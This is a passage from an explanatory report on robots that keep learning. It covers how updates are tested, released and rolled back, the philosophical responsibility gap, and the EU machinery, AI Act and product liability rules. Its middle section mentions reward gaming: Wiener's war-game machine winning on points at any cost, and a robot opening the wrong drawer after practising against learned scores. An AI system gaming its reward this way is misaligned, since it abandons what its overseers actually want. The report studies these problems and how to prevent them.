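| Gripper moved 10 cm | 43% | 73% | 50% | 60% | 56% | 91% | 98% |
| Transparent bottles | 49% | 46% | 43% | 65% | 65% | 58% | 66% |
| No change | 86% | 98% | 81% | 84% | 78% | 93% | 89% |

Learning clearly helped, since 800 attempts are a tiny fraction of the 580,000 used to train the original policy. But 12 of the 36 updates scored below the policy they were meant to replace. Some of these drops are small enough to be noise in 50 trials, though the fall from 75% to 51% with the longer gripper is probably too large for that. Updates based on more attempts were both better and safer, and with 400 or 800 attempts, only one update in 12 scored lower than the policy it was meant to replace.

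The length of training mattered as much as the amount of data. In one update, the success rate rose for about 500,000 training steps, then dropped below that of the original policy and never recovered. Nothing in the training process indicated when to stop. The team also ran five updates in a row, each starting from the last, and found no significant drop in performance compared with single updates. They didn't measure how the later updates affected performance under the earlier conditions, so this experiment can't rule out forgetting.

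Each update weakens the earlier test evidence because it changes numbers that the network uses in every situation. Improving the robot's grip on a bottle can change how it handles a cup. In simulation, the Toyota team took a policy that had learned many tasks and trained it further on turning a cup upside down. Its success rate fell to 33.5%, and in 89 of 200 trials the robot never moved from its starting position. The same procedure did at least as well as training from scratch on 15 of 16 tasks, so the average did not reveal this failure. Old trials still give some reason to expect the new version to work, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much.

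A robot that learns continuously makes the problem worse. Testing one version of the phone-packing policy 120 times takes about eight hours on one robot, and by then the policy would have changed again. The policy also did better with less frequent updates, reaching 86.7% when the fleet received a new version every 500 training steps and 75.0% when it received one every 100 steps.

Periodic approved updates are the best choice for most robots that work near people or valuable objects. The robots record their attempts, a separate computer uses the recordings to train an update, and the robots receive the update only after it passes a test. The drawback is that a known fault stays in use until the next release. Continuous learning makes sense for robots that work behind a fence, handle cheap objects, and have strict limits on force and speed. A frozen policy suits a fixed workstation where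 little changes, as long as someone keeps measuring its success rate.

Some checking can happen before any physical trial. Lei and colleagues estimate a new policy's performance from stored attempts and use the estimate to decide whether to accept an update. This takes few resources, but the estimate is least reliable where the new policy does something the old one never tried.

### Releasing an update

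A careful release could go as follows. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately, but the sequence as a whole is engineering judgement.

1. The team freezes the candidate, gives it a version number and decides what result would count as a pass. Deciding beforehand prevents anyone from lowering the bar after seeing the scores.
2. The candidate does a fixed set of tests, covering old tasks as well as new ones and including the conditions behind past failures. The forgetting experiments are good evidence that old tasks belong in the set.
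3. The physical trials take place on robots that supplied no training data. The stool result is strong evidence for this step, though it doesn't settle how many robots are enough.
4. The old and new versions do the same tests on the same days, in random order.
5. A few robots receive the new version first.
6. Every attempt is logged with its version number, and the old version stays ready to run.

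Using the fixed tests to pick the best of several candidates can overstate how well the winner performs. Suppose a team trains 20 candidates that all truly succeed 90% of the time, tests each 50 times and releases the best. The winner will score about 97% on average, with the extra 7 points due to luck. The team should therefore test the winner again with new starting positions and objects, and report only that result. Over many releases, developers may also tune their training to the fixed tests, so it makes sense to keep some tests hidden from them.

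*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* provides the most thoroughly tested method for the comparison in step 4. The evaluators set up each scene by matching the camera's view to a stored picture, then ran every policy on it in random order before moving on to the next scene. They didn't know which policy was running, so they couldn't score a favourite policy more leniently.

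The team also had other people recheck about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials. These reviewers disagreed with the recorded result in 2.31% of the trials they checked. That is a small error when comparing success rates of 50% and 70%, but it is larger than the 2% failure rate of a robot that succeeds 98% of the time.

Even a good test will miss small regressions, which is the main argument for a staged rollout. Suppose four of the 96 phone-packing robots run the new version for two hours and make about 120 attempts. The team has agreed to go back to the old version if it sees seven or more failures. If the new version still succeeds 98% of the time, the chance of a needless rollback is 1%. If its success rate has dropped to 90%, the team has a 96% chance of catching the drop. The four robots would fail about 12 times in those two hours, compared with about 288 failures if the whole fleet had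 been updated. The team would probably miss a drop to 95%, so the next stage needs more robots and more time. The arithmetic is standard, but none of the robot studies here tested such a rule, and the threshold should be much stricter for failures that could hurt someone.

The logs should contain the version number, the camera images, the commands, the result, every intervention and every filter override. Without the version number, nobody can tell whether a failure came before or after an update. Some updates also create legal duties, and the same records are useful for meeting them.

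Rolling back to the old version is quick if every robot keeps a copy, but it takes more than restoring the policy file. The robot also needs the failure detector thresholds set for that version, and possibly its camera calibration. The old version may perform worse than it did in its last test, because the robot's fingers have worn since then. The bad version's attempts also remain in the training store, and unless someone reviews or removes them, any attempts wrongly marked as successes can be used to train the next update.

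## Law and responsibility for machines that keep learning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal Science, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that learning machines may develop strategies their programmers didn't foresee, at rates that baffle them. By the time anyone understands what such a machine is doing, it may be too late to intervene. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to win war games. If the rules for victory don't match what people want, the machine might win on points and sacrifice everything its country cares about.

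Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist whose checkers program had learned to play better than he did, replied that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

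Samuel was right that a robot's goals come from people. Kohl and Stone, for example, chose speed as the reward for their robot dogs. But the winning gait surprised them. It did follow from their instructions, as Samuel could answer, but they couldn't have predicted it without running the training. His exception for malfunctions doesn't cover every surprise either. When practice with Robometer's scores made a robot open the wrong drawer more often, nobody had intended it and no part of the system had broken.

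Wiener's war game describes reward gaming well. His point about speed holds for a robot's movements but not for its learning. An arm that receives 50 commands a second carries out about 12 of them in the quarter of a second a person needs to react, so nobody can check its movements one by one. Learning on real hardware is much slower, and developers can hold back every update until they have tested it. If a robot's learning changes its behavior faster than supervisors can check, it is usually because someone decided to release updates that fast.

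The same worry still makes the news. In April, *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* (Riddle, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, said scientists were claiming a key breakthrough in robots that figure out complex tasks on their own. Experts questioned how much risk comes with putting robots in charge of their own learning. "In charge" overstates the role of the trial-and-error robots described so far, since people choose the task, the reward and when practice stops. ENPIRE comes closest because its coding agents rewrote the training code, but people had judged and locked the success test the agents worked towards.

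### The responsibility gap

We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they knew enough about how it would behave and had some control over it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the maker and the operator of a learning machine can't, in principle, predict its future behaviour, so they can't fairly be held responsible for it. If he is right, society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

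Suppose a packing arm records its attempts during the day. Overnight, its supplier trains an update on the recordings, runs 50 trials without a failure and installs the new version at 6 a.m. At 10 a.m. the arm swings out sideways, which nobody has ever seen it do, and breaks a worker's wrist.

Nobody could have predicted that particular swing, but the supplier could have known that updates sometimes make a robot worse, that 50 trials without a failure don't rule out a dangerous fault, and that a speed or force limit would make any collision milder. We blame a driver for overtaking on a blind bend even though the driver couldn't know which car was coming. If the supplier left out an obvious limit, it is to blame in the same way.

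Matthias's argument is stronger if the supplier took every reasonable precaution and the arm still hurt someone, because then perhaps nobody is to blame. This can also happen when an ordinary crane fails because of a crack no inspection could have found. But the crane's design stays the same for years, while the arm gets a new policy every night, so learning creates many more opportunities for such accidents.

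Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices, and blaming whoever was in control is only one of them. People can also demand reasons from someone, or expect them to put things right. The supplier can't explain why the network produced the swing, but it can explain why it thought 50 trials were enough, pay the worker, and change its procedure. Tigard also thinks these practices can extend to the machines themselves. That is harder to accept, because engineers can correct an arm's policy but the arm can't give reasons or understand a complaint. A worker who has received money and an explanation may also still reasonably ask whether anyone did wrong.

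Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers several separate gaps. The table applies their division to the packing arm, with an example of something that would help with each gap.

| Gap | Question after the injury | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Did anyone do wrong? | An agreed minimum of testing before each release |
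| Moral accountability | Who can explain to the worker what happened? | Someone who understands how the update was trained |
| Public accountability | Can an inspector find out who decided what? | Records that outsiders can demand |
| Active responsibility | Did anyone know beforehand that preventing this was their job? | A named person who approves every update |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want to keep machines under "meaningful human control". Roughly, the machine should respond to the reasons that matter to people, such as the worker's safety, and at least one person should understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. The 6 a.m. update does not meet this standard if it installs automatically and nobody reads the results.

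Their division seems more useful than arguing about whether there is a gap, because a company can close some gaps without closing others. It can name an approver even if philosophers never agree about culpability. The law can also make someone pay for the wrist without first deciding who was to blame.

### Which European rules have started

Most of the European rules written with learning machines in mind don't apply yet.

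| Rules | Position on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machinery Directive (2006) | Applies until 20 January 2027 |
| Product liability directive of 1985 | Applies, and will continue to cover products placed on the market before 9 December 2026 |
| AI omnibus, which changes how the AI Act treats machinery | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| New Product Liability Directive | Will cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |
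| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |

The start date of the EU Machinery Regulation still causes confusion. Cyprus's labour inspectorate gives it as 14 January 2027 in Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026), published on 5 October, but the corrected legal text gives 20 January.

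### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets special requirements for machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", but its list of definitions doesn't include that phrase. The company Cristal Standards (2025) warns that the phrase covers much more than many technologists would assume. A robot that changes its own policy while working surely qualifies. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a policy learned by trial and error in a laboratory and then frozen.

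The control system of such a machine must not let it act "beyond its defined task and movement space". Engineers can enforce a movement space with joint limits or a fence, but the limits of a task are harder to define. A robot that opens the wrong drawer is still within its movement space. It has gone beyond its task only if the manufacturer defined that task as opening the middle drawer, rather than opening drawers in general.

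Under the regulation, all control systems must also prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, expressly including changes the machine makes during its learning phase. Read literally, this requirement would oblige the supplier of the packing arm to ensure that no overnight update could be dangerous, which testing cannot establish for a large neural network. The practical solution is to keep limits on speed, force and position outside the policy. An update could still make the arm clumsy, but the limits would prevent it from hitting someone at full speed.

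The manufacturer's risk assessment is narrower. It must cover hazards that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market and that would arise from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. That wording does not cover changes that nobody intended or foresaw, which are the kind that worried Matthias.

Other requirements concern what happens once the machine is in use:

- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times in order to keep it safe. The regulation doesn't specify how, but keeping the previous version ready to run is an obvious way.
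- For a self-evolving machine, the manufacturer must enable recording of how its safety software makes safety-related decisions, and each record must last one year.
- A log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale must last five years.
- Where relevant, the machine must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why.

The last of these is hard to achieve with a network that outputs joint movements without reasons. The regulation makes a general allowance for objectives that the state of the art makes impossible to meet, requiring the manufacturer to get as close as possible.

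The records are also limited to safety software. An investigator could use them to find out why a system for detecting people failed to stop the packing arm, but perhaps not why the policy swung the arm sideways. A manufacturer that wants to understand its own accidents will need to log the policy's actions too.

Some learning systems also need an assessment by an outside body. The European Parliament's summary of the regulation, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories that require one. They include safety components that use machine learning, have self-evolving behaviour and ensure a safety function. An example would be a camera system that keeps learning to recognise people and stops the arm when someone comes close. If the system is built into a machine, the requirement covers only that system. A policy that only decides how to pack boxes doesn't need an outside assessment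 on this ground, even if it keeps learning.

A supplier can avoid the outside assessment for self-evolving systems by letting the policy learn and keeping the safety functions fixed. This incentive is sensible because test results for a fixed safety function stay valid when the policy changes. But a supplier may describe a learned system as part of the packing software even though people depend on it for their safety.

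Technical standards supply much of the detail that the law leaves out. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, whose two parts cover the robot and the complete installation around it. The main changes concern the reliability of safety functions, robots that share a space with people, and cybersecurity. They give engineers a better basis for setting limits outside a policy, but don't explain how to train a policy or approve its updates. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes that harmonised standards on AI aren't yet available under the regulation.

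### How the AI omnibus changed the rules for machines

A safety system that uses AI could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. To avoid this overlap, the EU moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex in July 2026. Products under Section A must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems directly. For products under Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the high-risk requirements come through the law for that product.

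The European Commission must therefore add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the amendments, these requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. One of those rules requires developers of systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. False successes in a robot's training data can cause such a feedback loop.

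Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo". It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record of why. Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but the article argues that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

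The objection is only partly convincing. The omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in products under Section A until 2 August 2028, so leaving machinery there wouldn't have protected the forklift driver any sooner. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require records for self-evolving safety systems, though perhaps not for a brake whose network no longer learns. The larger risk will come later if the Commission's additions are delayed or weak, because machinery won't have the AI Act's own requirements to fall back on. EUROGIP likewise expects the effect to depend on what the additions contain.

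The omnibus may also make it easier to test learning machines outside a laboratory. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in products covered by Section B if they first set detailed rules and notify the Commission. These tests are meant to check whether a system meets the requirements, so the text doesn't give robots general permission to practise among the public.

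### Who pays when a learning product causes harm

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the worker with the broken wrist has to prove that the product was defective, that they were injured, and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale.

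EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that the original proposal mentioned only an ability to continue to learn. The final wording also fits a robot that doesn't learn by itself but gains abilities through its supplier's updates.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. A learning robot's harmful behaviour may not have existed on the day of sale, so this defence would have been a large loophole. The directive closes it for defects due to software, software updates or missing safety updates, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. The supplier that installed the 6 a.m. version therefore couldn't argue that the arm had been safe when it left the factory.

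The supplier could still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the arm was under its control. This defence is the legal version of Matthias's point about unpredictability. The supplier will probably find it difficult to prove, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether this supplier did. More trials or a simulation of people walking past might have revealed the swing. Countries may also exclude this defence by keeping existing rules or by introducing new ones for specific kinds of product.

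The worker may have trouble explaining what went wrong inside a neural network. Under the directive, if the worker presents a plausible claim, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. For example, if the packing arm left its defined movement space, it broke a rule of the Machinery Regulation, which could establish the defect without anyone having to explain the network. The supplier may try to rebut these presumptions.

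The two laws work together less well on records. An injured worker has three years to bring a claim, from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. But the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep data on safety decisions for only one year, and only to demonstrate compliance to an authority. A worker who goes to court after 18 months may find that the manufacturer has deleted the most useful data. Injured workers and their unions should ask straight away for the data to be preserved.

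More than one company may be liable. If another firm made the policy and the supplier built it into the arm, the worker can claim the full amount from either, and no contract can take away that right. Liability is less clear if the factory trains its own updates. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back into service counts as its manufacturer. But under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a need for certain new protective measures, such as guards that require changes to the safety controls. Most retraining probably won't meet that definition. The factory might still be liable as the maker of the new policy, because the directive treats software as a product and covers anyone who develops a product for their own use.

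The directive covers injuries, but not damage to property used exclusively for work, so the factory couldn't use it to claim for a crushed pallet or the arm itself. It also leaves other national rules in place, which can allow claims against an employer.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. They can't strengthen or weaken its protection except where the directive allows it. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

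A correction published in May 2026 confirms that the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Suppose a factory has two identical packing arms, one placed on the market in November 2026 and the other in January 2027. Both receive the same faulty update in March 2027. The new directive applies to the January arm, while the November arm stays under the 1985 rules if the update doesn't count as a substantial modification.

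### Approving changes in advance

None of these laws makes an outside body approve each update to an ordinary packing arm. Such approval could work without a full application every time, as it can for medical software in the United States. In 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve "predetermined change control plans", and in December 2024 the agency published its final guidance on plans for AI software. A manufacturer submits a plan along with the product. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without asking again, as long as it follows the plan. Plans are voluntary, and changes outside an authorised plan may need a new application.

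A plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it expects to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result, decide whether it passes, and release it. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. The plan can cover changes that the software makes automatically.

For the packing arm, a plan might allow the policy to learn new ways to grip boxes within a certain range of sizes and weights. It would not allow changes to the speed limit, the force limit or the system that detects people. Every update would have to pass a fixed set of trials, including some with a dummy beside the arm, and the supplier would have to restore the old version if failures rose above a stated level. The supplier would need a new approval before the arm could start handling glass bottles.

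European law already includes part of this idea. The AI Act doesn't treat a change to a learning system as a substantial modification if the developer specified it at the first assessment. The Machinery Regulation's definition also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. But no outside body has to judge whether the supplier's plan for changes to the packing arm is good. The Commission also doesn't have to carry over Article 43 of the AI Act, which contains the rule on specified changes, to machinery.

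A plan of this kind would be a good model for periodic updates to robots that work near people, but the testing would make it much harder to use for nightly updates. A developer of software that reads X-rays can run a new version on thousands of stored images in an afternoon, whereas a robot has to move real boxes. At four minutes a trial, a single arm would need more than 250 hours per version to detect a drop in its success rate from 98% to 97%. A fleet of 96 robots could finish in under three hours, but people would have to label and reset every trial.
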